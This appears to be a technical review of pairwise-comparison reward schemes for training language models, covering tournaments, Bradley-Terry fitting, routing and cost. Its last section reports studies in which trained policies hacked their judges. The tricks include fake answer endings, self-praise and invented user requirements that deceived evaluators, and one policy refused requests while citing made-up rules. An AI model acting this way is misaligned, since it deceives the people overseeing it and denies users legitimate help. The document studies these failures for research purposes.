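Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. The averages over all five tasks support this, but the differences between schemes are almost entirely due to one task. On the other four, the seeded knockout has the lowest average of the five schemes, and the anchor matches comparing every pair with only seven comparisons. All five schemes clearly improved on the starting policy, so the experiment is better evidence for training on comparisons than for any particular way of choosing them.

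The win rate on nearby search also seems to change quickly during training. In a separate run that skipped the fine-tuning step and started from Qwen3-8B, it rose from zero to a peak of 71% within 160 steps. Learning slightly faster, whether because of the scheme or by chance, could therefore add many points to the win rate.

Zhang and colleagues give one figure per scheme and task, without error bars or results from repeated training runs. If each of the 250 requests counts as a single win or loss, a mean win rate of about 33% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The two evaluators and several criteria per request probably lower that error somewhat, but variation between training runs adds to it. The 0.4-point gap between the seeded knockout and all pairs is far too small to interpret, and the 5.1-point gap between the anchor and all pairs is more suggestive but not conclusive.

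Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' evaluations with human ones and found 73.9% agreement. This makes it unlikely that the large gain over the starting policy is only an artefact of the judge, but it can't confirm the order of schemes that are a few points apart.

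### Using the saved comparisons for larger groups

In the same study, group size affected the win rate more than the choice of scheme did. With the seeded knockout, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two answers, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. On one-day trips, going from eight to 16 answers raised the win rate from 34.9% to 58.0%.

Savings also grow with group size:

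| Answers in the group | Seeded knockout | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 28 |
| 16 | 30 | 120 |
| 64 | 126 | 2,016 |

A knockout among 16 answers takes about as many comparisons as a round-robin among eight, and the policy trained with it scored 41.8%, against 32.9% for the policy trained with the round-robin. This isn't an entirely fair test, because with groups of 16 the policy generates and learns from twice as many answers per update. Zhang and colleagues also did not report a policy trained with a round-robin among 16. The knockout may lose more accuracy at that size, because it skips three quarters of the pairs instead of half.

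The policy trained on groups of 16 did much better than two policies trained with pointwise scoring, which reached 16.4% and 17.2%. That gap doesn't isolate the benefit of comparisons, because the knockout judge's input included the policy's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while the pointwise judge's input was only the final answer.

### Repeated knockouts for research reports

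Yang and colleagues run several knockout brackets with random draws, instead of one seeded bracket, and add up each answer's points. In their basic version, the judge compares two answers at a time, and the one it picks gets a point and advances. One knockout among eight answers takes seven calls. In another version, the judge sees four answers at once and picks two winners. It does this for two groups of four, then for a third group made up of the four winners. This takes three calls, but each is longer because the judge has to read four answers.

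After all the repeats, the system rescales the points so the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It adds a separate reward for following the required format, and GRPO then computes the advantages as usual.

The judge in this study, Qwen2.5-72B, ran at temperature zero, which largely removes random variation between identical calls. Repeating a knockout therefore helps mainly by comparing new pairs and sometimes by showing the judge an old pair in a different order. If the eight answers are equally good, four knockouts use 28 calls and cover about 19 different pairs on average, while a round-robin covers all 28 pairs with the same number of calls.

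A training example from Yang and colleagues shows how much the draw can matter. The top answer in the group had three points after two knockouts. If these are total points, as in the published algorithm, a different answer won each knockout, and each winner lost its first match in the other one.

### Do more repeats train a better policy?

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, for policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with groups of eight answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers during training and evaluated the finished policies. The first checkpoint came after one pass through the training data (step 600), and the second after two (step 1,100).

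| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Matches of two, 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Matches of two, 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Matches of two, 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Matches of two, 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Matches of two, 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, 1 tournament | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
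| Groups of four, 2 tournaments | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four, 3 tournaments | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Groups of four, 4 tournaments | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four, 8 tournaments | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that, at the first checkpoint, the policy trained with three knockouts led the one trained on all pairs by 6.03 points. By the second checkpoint, the three-knockout policy had lost 4.47 points and trailed by 2.76. The best policy at the second checkpoint, trained with eight tournaments in groups of four, had been the worst at the first. Across the ten tournament settings, the rank correlation between the two checkpoints is −0.27, so ranking well at the first did not predict ranking well at the second.

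Repeating the tournament more times did not steadily improve the score. With groups of four, running two tournaments or four gave almost the same score at the first checkpoint, but running three gave about seven points less. There is no obvious reason why three should be much worse than both two and four.

Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournaments suit different stages of training. Early on, answers vary widely and a strict knockout removes the weak ones. Later, the answers are all fairly good, and larger groups with several winners give a softer signal. This may be partly true, but it doesn't explain the dip at three repeats or why four knockouts with matches of two did so well at the second checkpoint.

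Chance could explain most of the pattern. Each policy comes from one training run, and the ten tournament policies' scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points at the first checkpoint and 3.1 at the second. If all ten settings were equally good, that spread would be noise between runs, and we would expect the best run to score about six points above the average at the first checkpoint. It scored 5.1 points above.

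The tournament policies averaged 47.1 and 51.8 at the two checkpoints, about one point more than the all-pairs policy each time. Scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 between runs, so reliably detecting a true difference of five points would take about eight runs per scheme, and detecting a difference of two points would take nearly 50. These results rule out a very large loss from using tournaments, but they don't show that tournaments are better or which tournament is best.

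### Results with another judge and other questions

To check that the policies hadn't just learned the training judge's preferences, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, score the policies from the first checkpoint. The table compares policies trained using all pairs with those trained using tournaments in groups of four.

| Reward | Training judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
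| Groups of four, 1 tournament | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Groups of four, 2 tournaments | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Groups of four, 3 tournaments | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Groups of four, 4 tournaments | 49.90 | 43.06 |

With the new judge, all four tournament policies scored higher than the all-pairs policy, by 3.1 to 7.6 points. The policies trained with two and four tournaments scored highest with both judges. The three-tournament policy was 3.65 points behind the all-pairs policy with the training judge but 3.21 points ahead with the new one, so its earlier low score seems to depend partly on the judge.

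Yang and colleagues repeated the new judge's evaluation three times, and each overall score had a standard deviation of less than 0.1. They take this as evidence that the improvements are stable, but it shows only that the judge's scores for the same policy vary little between evaluations. The uncertainty that matters here is how much results vary between training runs, and measuring that requires new training runs.

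Yang and colleagues also tested policies on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions. The policies trained with one to four knockouts, in matches of two answers, scored between 51.05 and 52.54. The policy trained by comparing every pair scored 51.69, so the choice of scheme made little difference there.

The evidence that tournaments beat pointwise scoring is stronger than any evidence that they beat comparing all pairs. Tournaments in groups of four beat both scoring baselines in two further sets of runs, one with a smaller policy and one with Qwen3-30B as the training judge. In each set, all four tournament settings were ahead at both checkpoints. Neither set included a policy trained on all-pairs comparisons.

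### Fewer calls save less time than expected

Training to the first checkpoint took 88.59 hours when comparing all pairs and 59.65 hours with a single knockout. The single knockout used 75% fewer judge calls but reduced training time by only 33%. Training took 62.91 hours with two knockouts, 67.77 with three and 73.05 with four.

Each extra knockout therefore added only three to five hours, which suggests that about 55 hours of each run did not depend on the number of matches. Pointwise scoring used one more call than a single knockout but took 11.48 hours in total. Longer answers, longer judge prompts and waiting between rounds could all contribute to the difference, but the published times aren't broken down by cause. In this setup, replacing all-pairs comparison with two knockouts would halve the number of judge calls and shorten training by 29%.

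## Can rewards be fitted from a small share of the comparisons?

How far an answer gets in a knockout depends partly on which opponents it meets. A training system can correct for this by fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the verdicts, even if the judge compared only some of the pairs. In one training study, strengths fitted from 18 comparisons per group of eight worked about as well as win rates from all 28. The same study saved even more judge calls by leaving out groups in which an exact checker had already separated good answers from bad ones.

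### Win rates against different opponents

Win rates can put answers in the wrong order when some have met weaker opponents than others. Suppose a system has five judge calls for four answers, A to D from best to worst. The judge compares A with B in both orders, C with D in both orders, and B with C once, and every verdict is correct. C wins two of its three comparisons and B wins only one of three, so C has the higher win rate even though B beat it. This happens because B's other two comparisons were against the best answer, while C's were against the worst.

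A Bradley-Terry fit finds the strengths $s_i$ that minimize

$$-\sum_{(i,j)}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $i$ is the winner and $j$ the loser of each verdict, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on large strengths. At the minimum, every answer satisfies

$$w_i-\sum_{j}p_{ij}=\lambda s_i$$

where $w_i$ is its number of wins, $p_{ij}$ is its modelled chance of beating opponent $j$, and the sum runs over its comparisons. If $\lambda$ is small, an answer's strength settles where its expected number of wins against those particular opponents nearly equals its actual number. One win in three is a good result if the two losses came against a very strong opponent.

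| Answer | Wins | Win rate | Strength, λ = 0.01 | Strength, λ = 0.1 | Strength, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 5.01 | 2.43 | 0.65 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.35 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | −5.01 | −2.43 | −0.65 |

With the two lighter penalties, the fit puts B above C. After GRPO's normalization, B's advantage is +0.26 with $\lambda=0.1$, compared with −0.45 if the reward is the win rate. With $\lambda=1$, the order is wrong again. A heavy penalty keeps all the strengths close together, so the model predicts nearly even odds for every comparison, and each strength approaches the answer's wins minus its losses, divided by $2\lambda$. The fit then ignores which opponents each answer faced, although its purpose is to account for them.

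The Bradley-Terry model can work with missing comparisons because it has few unknowns. A complete table of win probabilities for $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers, while Bradley-Terry has $n-1$ (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For eight answers, the table has 28 free numbers and Bradley-Terry has seven.

### The comparisons have to connect every answer

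Without the call on B against C, the example would have two separate pairs, with A judged better than B and C better than D. Adding the same number to the strengths of both C and D would fit these verdicts equally well, so the verdicts could not determine how the two pairs compare. The penalty would still produce rewards, with A equal to C and B equal to D. Those rewards would look normal, but the ties would come from the penalty and not from the judge.

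A single ranking requires a connected set of comparisons, but connectedness doesn't guarantee finite strengths without a penalty. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for finite strengths, which Ford proved in 1957. For every split of the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that has beaten one in the other group. No answer beat A in the example, so A's strength grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

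Connecting $n$ answers takes at least $n-1$ comparisons. Exactly $n-1$ comparisons that connect all the answers form a spanning tree, a network without loops. A tree never meets Ford's condition, because some order of the answers always agrees with every verdict. The verdicts therefore can't contradict each other, so a wrong one goes unnoticed. In a tree of eight answers, the 80% judge gets all seven verdicts right in only 21% of groups.

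Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, used such trees to detect unreliable reasoning. A language model wrote five solutions to a problem and then judged four pairs of them. The researchers fitted penalized strengths and repeated the process with new random trees. The rankings could change considerably from one tree to the next, and more so on problems the model tended to get wrong. Some of that variation may come from the judge and some from the choice of pairs, and either would make a single tree a risky basis for a reward. Their method detected unreliable answers less well when the penalty $\lambda$ was above 1, while lighter penalties made little difference.

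### Which comparisons give accurate strengths?

Some sets of comparisons are much more informative than others of the same size. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, analyze this by treating the comparisons as an electrical network, in which each comparison is a wire with a resistance of one unit. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ between two answers is low when many short, separate routes connect them. For a large number of answers $n$, the error in the estimated difference between two strengths is, with high probability, at most of the order

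$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{G}$$

where $G$ is the network's spectral gap, which is small if a few comparisons are all that holds two parts of the network together. The first term depends on the pair in question, and the second on the whole network.

The table applies the resistance idea to eight answers of nearly equal quality, for which the standard error of a difference in strength is roughly $2\sqrt{R_{ij}}$. The values are for the two answers with the highest resistance between them. They are only a rough guide, because the theory covers large groups and unpenalized fits.

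| Arrangement | Comparisons | Highest resistance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each answer meets the next | 7 | 7.00 | 5.3 |
| Anchor, one answer meets all the others | 7 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
| Ring, a chain with its ends joined | 8 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
| Three opponents each, linked like the corners of a cube | 12 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

For scale, an answer that wins 80% of the time is 1.39 stronger than its opponent. Even all 28 comparisons therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about a single pair, as the win rates did in the running example. The first few additional comparisons help the most. Adding one between the ends of the chain reduces the highest resistance from 7 to 2, because two routes then connect every pair.

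In a well-connected network where the judge compares each pair at most once, the resistance between answers $i$ and $j$ is roughly $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of opponents answer $i$ has. An answer with only one or two opponents therefore stays uncertain no matter how thoroughly the judge compares the rest.

Han and colleagues also describe a network that resembles a system with two anchors. The judge compares each anchor $L$ times with every other answer but never compares the anchors with each other. Adding answers to the group reduces the random error in the estimated difference between the anchors, but not its bias. In their example, where one anchor would beat the other 80% of the time, the bias makes the estimate too large by about $3/(4L)$.

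A system needs a smaller share of the pairs as the group grows. According to Fang and colleagues, if the pairs are chosen at random from a group of $n$ answers, the share must be at least of the order $\log n/n$. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 26% for eight answers and 6.5% for 64. These results assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers' strengths, which is not true of Swiss pairing and other adaptive methods.

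### A test with 45 chatbots

Xu and colleagues, whose ranking model includes a reliability factor for each judge, tested sparse comparisons on 45 language models, which form 990 possible pairs. They kept a random connected subset of these pairs, refitted the models' strengths, and measured the correlation with the results from all 990 pairs.

With 44 pairs, the minimum that connects 45 models, the correlation was 0.61. With 88 pairs, it was 0.84, and with 132 it was 0.88. Adding more pairs helped little after that. The correlation peaked at 0.93 with 27% of the pairs and was 0.88 with 44%, probably because of which pairs the random selection kept.

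The jump from 0.61 to 0.84 fits the theory, since a tree has only one path between any two models and extra pairs add more. But Xu and colleagues kept the total number of comparisons fixed, so each pair got more verdicts when there were fewer pairs. The test therefore doesn't show that a system can skip 91% of its judge calls. In a rollout group, each pair normally gets one or two verdicts.

The percentages also don't carry over to small groups. Twice the minimum number of pairs is 9% of all pairs for 45 models, but half of all pairs (14 of 28) for eight answers.

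### Live opponents and routing

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted strengths from partial comparisons while training a policy on mathematics and science problems. These problems have known answers, so an exact checker marks each attempt right or wrong. If a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong ones, the system uses the marks alone as rewards. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the marks would produce advantages of zero, so the system sends the group to a judge. This choice between checker and judge is called routing.

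The judge starts work before all eight attempts are finished:

1. The second attempt to finish meets the first, and the third meets both of them.
2. Each of the other five meets three live opponents, which are the current best, median and worst of the attempts that have already arrived. The system ranks those attempts by their win rates so far.
3. For each pair, the judge sees both attempts in random order, along with the correct final answer, and picks a winner or declares a tie.
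4. After the last comparison, the system fits penalized Bradley-Terry strengths and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. These become the rewards.

This takes at most $1+2+3\times5=18$ comparisons instead of 28. For $n$ attempts the maximum is $3n-6$, which gives 42 instead of 120 for 16 attempts and 186 instead of 2,016 for 64. Unlike Swiss pairing, the scheme has no fixed rounds, so the judge can compare early attempts while the policy is still generating the slower ones.

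Every new attempt is compared with an earlier one, so the attempts are always connected. But some are compared more often than others. An attempt that finishes first and stays in the lead is compared with all seven others, while the last to finish is compared with only three. The system therefore uses raw win rates only to choose opponents, not as rewards.

Zhou and colleagues use a fairly strong penalty. Their objective counts every verdict twice, so it is equivalent to $\lambda=0.5$ in the formula above if each win counts in full. With this value, C would lead B by only 0.04 in the four-answer example. The fit probably corrects more in their system, where each attempt is compared 4.5 times on average, but a lighter penalty might correct even more.

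### Results for six ways of assigning rewards

The policy was Ministral 3 8B Instruct, and the main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. Training ran for 1,500 steps with 480 attempts per step. Zhou and colleagues tested the policies on six benchmarks: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME (an American mathematics contest), the harder BeyondAIME, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The training data included no programming problems.

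In the table, the average calls per group includes groups with no judge calls, and the score is the mean over the six benchmarks.

| Source of rewards | Calls per judged group | Groups judged | Average calls per group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 0 | 0% | 0 | 46.3 |
| Pointwise scoring, every group | 8 | 100% | 8.0 | 47.3 |
| All pairs, every group | 28 | 100% | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| Checker, with pointwise scoring where marks agree | 8 | 47% | 3.8 | 51.3 |
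| Checker, with all pairs where marks agree | 28 | 45% | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Checker, with live opponents where marks agree | 18 | 43% | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Zhou and colleagues label the third row ArenaRL, but it compares every pair and doesn't use the seeded knockout of Zhang and colleagues.

The policy trained with live opponents scored 7.6 points higher than the one trained with the checker alone. It led on all six benchmarks, by 5.0 to 13.0 points. The policies trained with two other judges also clearly beat the checker-only policy. Part of the gap arose because the checker-only policy often stopped improving or got worse after the early stages of training.

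### Most of the saving came from choosing groups

Routing reduced the average number of calls per group for all-pairs comparison from 28 to 12.5, and the score rose from 51.6 to 53.5. Live opponents then reduced the average to 7.7, with almost no change in the score. The value of choosing groups is even clearer with routed pointwise scoring, which reached 51.3 with 3.8 calls per group. This nearly matched all-pairs comparison on every group, with less than a seventh of the calls.

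Routing may improve the policy as well as save calls, because a full ranking can penalize correct attempts. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct, and the judge ranks all six above the two wrong ones. The fifth and sixth attempts then have win rates below one half, so their advantages are −0.22 and −0.65, and training makes them less likely. The checker's marks would give all six correct attempts an advantage of +0.58.

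Comparisons still helped in the groups that went to the judge, where comparing all pairs scored 2.2 points higher than pointwise scoring but took 8.7 more calls per group. However, the pointwise judge could give only three marks (0, 0.5 and 1), and the attempts in each group it scored were either all correct or all wrong, so many of its marks must have tied. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

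Wu and colleagues fitted strengths to Swiss comparisons between attempts at fixing software bugs. They also found that judging more attempts didn't necessarily help. Their system compares failed attempts even when others in the group succeed. The table shows their results when they changed which attempts the judge compared, using Qwen3-14B and the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| Attempts compared | Tasks solved, average of three runs | Tasks solved at least once in three runs |
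|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Successes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Successes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Comparing successes as well as failures took more judge calls but did not increase the number of tasks solved. The differences are small, but they make it unclear whether the all-correct groups in *Reasoning Arena* were worth judging. Zhou and colleagues do not report separate results for all-correct and all-wrong groups.

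When every answer in a group is wrong, the judge can prefer one for a poor reason. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a counting problem is 27. One attempt guesses 41, and the other gets 20 by extending a pattern from small cases. The judge prefers the second, partly because it "shows some logical reasoning" and partly because 20 is closer to 27. The first reason is sensible, but a wrong number can be close to the right one by luck, and training would then reward that luck.

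### Time, cost and noise

Routing also reduces the number of attempts the policy has to generate. The checker-only system discards every group with identical marks and generates replacements, so it needed 908 attempts per step, compared with 455 when live opponents supplied the missing rewards. The time per step fell by 27% with live opponents and by 41% with all pairs. Live opponents saved less time despite using fewer judge calls, possibly because the policy trained with them wrote longer answers.

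These times do not include running the judge. At 60 groups per step and 7.7 calls per group, the system made about 460 judge calls per step. It avoided generating about 450 attempts with an eight-billion-parameter policy, but the judge it called was more than 80 times as large. Training took less time but may have used more computation in total.

Live opponents' 0.4-point lead over all pairs is too small to mean anything. Live opponents were 4.4 points ahead on AIME 2026 but 3.2 behind on AIME 2024 and 3.1 behind on AIME 2025, and each of these contests has only 30 questions. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so even the two-point differences in the table could be partly due to chance. They also didn't test 18 random pairs per group, which would show whether comparing each attempt with the best, median and worst attempts works better than comparing it with any three.

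Routing requires an exact checker. Without one, the judge would have to evaluate every group, and live opponents would save only 10 of the 28 calls. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a policy that way, so it is unknown whether such a policy would match one trained on all pairs.

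## Do policies learn to exploit a judge that compares?

A policy can learn to win comparisons without giving better answers, even when the judge compares every pair. This is a form of reward hacking, or gaining reward by exploiting a judge's errors. Many developers hope comparison makes hacking harder, because the judge can check each answer against another. Some results in image generation and creative writing support this hope, but two experiments that trained language models on pairwise verdicts do not. In one, a policy fooled both its judge and a much larger evaluator. In the other, comparison led to faster hacking than scoring.

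### Why a second answer might help

A judge may be less likely to accept a confident but wrong answer when it can compare that answer with a correct one. *UniCreative* (2026) trains models for creative writing with a pairwise judge, partly to reduce reward hacking, such as padding answers when the judge favors length.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), an early test of deliberate attacks, looked for phrases that improve a judge's verdict on any text that contains them. These phrases worked less well when the judge compared texts than when it scored them. One possible reason is that the judge saw each pair in both orders, so a phrase had to work in either position. The paper concluded that something else about comparison probably helped too.

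When Wang and colleagues trained image generators on scores, the generators drifted toward a dark style. To test whether the form of the reward mattered, the researchers kept the same scoring model but converted its scores into win rates within each group. They report much less darkening, and their benchmark result rose slightly, from 63.62 to 64.32. A judge that compared images directly raised it to 69.46.

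Converting scores into win rates doesn't remove the scoring model's bias toward dark images, because a darker image that scores higher still gets the higher reward. The conversion does limit the effect of a single unusual score. In a group of eight, an outlier can have an advantage of up to +2.65 with raw scores, while the top answer gets +1.53 with win rates from a complete ranking without ties. This may slow the drift, but it's no reason to expect the drift to stop.

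For text, *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a pairwise judge scored 1.01 points higher on the paper's writing test than one trained with a scoring model. The score-trained policy did suspiciously well on a different benchmark, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. But the two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. In a head-to-head comparison of two other policies on 166 prompts, the one trained with comparisons won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be chance.

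In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two of four policies trained with a model that scored one response at a time hacked it, and one of them ended up answering every prompt with repeated exclamation marks. A judge that compares responses has to be tested in training too, because a judge can look robust on a fixed set of answers and still fail on answers that a policy has optimized against it.

### Style can decide a close comparison

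On fixed answers, comparison can also be easier to manipulate than scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and had a model rewrite the one the judge had rejected to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They instructed the model to keep the factual content, including any mistakes, unchanged. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

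The judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared answers and about 9% when it scored them. Position bias is unlikely to explain this, since the judge compared each pair in both orders. Some rewrites may really have improved an answer, but the judge saw the same rewrites under both methods.

A second test used answers that followed all their formatting instructions equally well. The judges were told to consider only those instructions and could declare a tie. When scoring, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but when comparing, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. When the answers differed in quality, making the worse one more assertive made the judges' comparisons much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of its three instructions. Their scoring remained about as accurate as before.

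These results show a disadvantage of the finer distinctions that make comparison attractive. If a judge picks the more confident answer when two are nearly tied, GRPO trains the policy to sound more confident. However, Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy, and their judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, which might have made them easier to distract.

### Two judges, two ways to fail

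Liu and colleagues trained policies using judges with and without reasoning. Their reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b (about 120 billion parameters), labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-8B as pairwise judges. On held-out pairs, the version with reasoning agreed with the evaluator 94.8% of the time, and the version without reasoning 90.0%.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. They computed rewards by comparing all pairs, without adaptive selection. Both the training judge and the reference evaluator compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

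The policy trained without a reasoning judge showed ordinary reward hacking. It scored well with its own judge while its scores from the reference evaluator fell. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with both, but Liu and colleagues read its answers and found that it had learned to deceive the reference evaluator too.

The policy's answers included text meant to look like the end of the answer, repeated praise of their own quality, and invented requirements that the user had never stated. Inventing requirements is particularly suited to comparison, because the policy's answer meets them and the competing answer appears to fail them. The judge already had instructions to treat answers written to manipulate it as very poor.

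The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The table shows the scores in percent, with and without the benchmark's statistical adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
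| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61.9 |

An eight-billion-parameter model matched o3, a far stronger model, because GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own. The policy trained with a pointwise judge had instead learned to deceive by refusing requests and citing made-up rules. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on creative writing, even though GPT-4.1 was shown a competing answer. On hard prompts, the pairwise-trained policy did far better than the pointwise-trained one. This may be because it was trained on comparisons, but its judge was also twice as large.

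High agreement with the evaluator therefore did not stop the policy from exploiting the reasoning judge. The 94.8% figure comes from ordinary answers by other models, which contained none of the tricks the policy later discovered. The judge had also been trained on the evaluator's written reasoning and may have learned the evaluator's weaknesses. An experiment with pointwise judges fits this explanation: when Liu and colleagues left out this training, the policies fooled only their own judges, not the evaluator.

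Deception can also appear late. With pointwise reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the reference evaluator rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, probably because the policies had found an effective trick. A comparison of ranking schemes that stops after a few hundred steps could miss this stage. The pairwise results come from a small experiment with one starting model, because pairwise training was slow.

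### The same number of judge calls

A pairwise judge usually gets more calls than a pointwise one, which can hide the effect of comparison. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind experiment that removed this difference in an appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

The policy solved mathematics problems. In the pairwise version, the judge compared two of the policy's solutions and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1; the other received 0. In the baseline, the judge evaluated one solution at a time, with seven votes per solution instead of the usual eight, so that both versions used the same number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that showing the judge a correct solution would stop it from accepting a wrong one.

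The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster. Kenton and colleagues explain that comparison trained the policy more efficiently toward what the judge preferred, but did not help the judge recognize correct solutions, because its preferences also depended on things other than correctness.

Forced choices may have contributed. If a policy solves 70% of problems and its successes are independent, both solutions are right or both are wrong in 58% of pairs, so the verdict can't depend on which answer is correct. Two solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the real share is higher. A judge that evaluates solutions separately can reject two wrong ones, but a pairwise judge has to give one of them the full reward and may favor the more persuasive one.

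The experiment was preliminary. It did not separate training problems from validation problems, and the researchers did not analyse in detail how the policy won its comparisons. It is still the most direct evidence that comparison alone does not prevent hacking.

### Which errors does a policy find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. A policy learns a trick only if it first produces the trick by chance and the judge then rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether the rates of these two events predict which trick a policy will exploit first.

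The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. The judges checked each answer against a known solution instead of comparing answers with each other. Some judges would accept answers consisting of a single bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy used each of 14 such tricks and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure.

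Each training step used 256 answers. If, for example, 2% of them contain a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, about three answers earn a reward for it. If another trick works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers, about one answer earns a reward. The first trick should take over sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with an accuracy of 93.3% was exploited in one of three.

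Fixing only the most obvious flaw may not help much. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had dominated before, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. Exposure predicts only the first trick. Once that trick fills most of a group, another can replace it if the policy still sometimes produces the other trick and the judge accepts it more often.

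These predictions depended on an artificial starting point. The original policy used any of the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to use them more often. In most runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples used the tricks. In six more runs, they added only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one the policy would exploit first in every run.

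For a pairwise judge, the natural counterpart of the acceptance rate is how often an answer with the trick beats an ordinary answer from the same policy. If answers with the trick win more than half of these comparisons, training favours the trick, and it will spread sooner if the policy already uses it often. This suggests that confident phrasing and extra length are more immediate risks than strange text that the policy almost never produces. None of these studies tested this prediction with a pairwise judge.

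Comparison may also weaken the protection that easy problems gave in the main runs. All the exploitation in those runs occurred on hard problems, where few honest answers passed, so an accepted trick earned a large advantage. On easy problems, most honest answers passed too, so a trick gained little. Win rates can vary even among good answers, so under comparison a stylistic trick could also raise the reward on easy prompts.

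### When every answer uses the same trick

Relative rewards can spread a trick through the whole group and then stop reacting to it. Suppose $k$ of $n$ answers use a trick, all the answers are otherwise equally good, and an answer with the trick beats one without it with probability $q$. The expected difference in win rate between the two kinds of answer is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

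This difference doesn't depend on $k$, so using the trick increases an answer's reward as long as at least one answer in the group lacks it. When all of them have it, the trick creates no difference in reward.

The table shows this for eight answers when answers with the trick always beat answers without it and all other comparisons count as ties. The last column shows the average score from a pointwise judge that gives 7 to answers with the trick and 5 to the others.

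| Answers with the trick | Advantage with it | Advantage without it | Average win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 7.00 |

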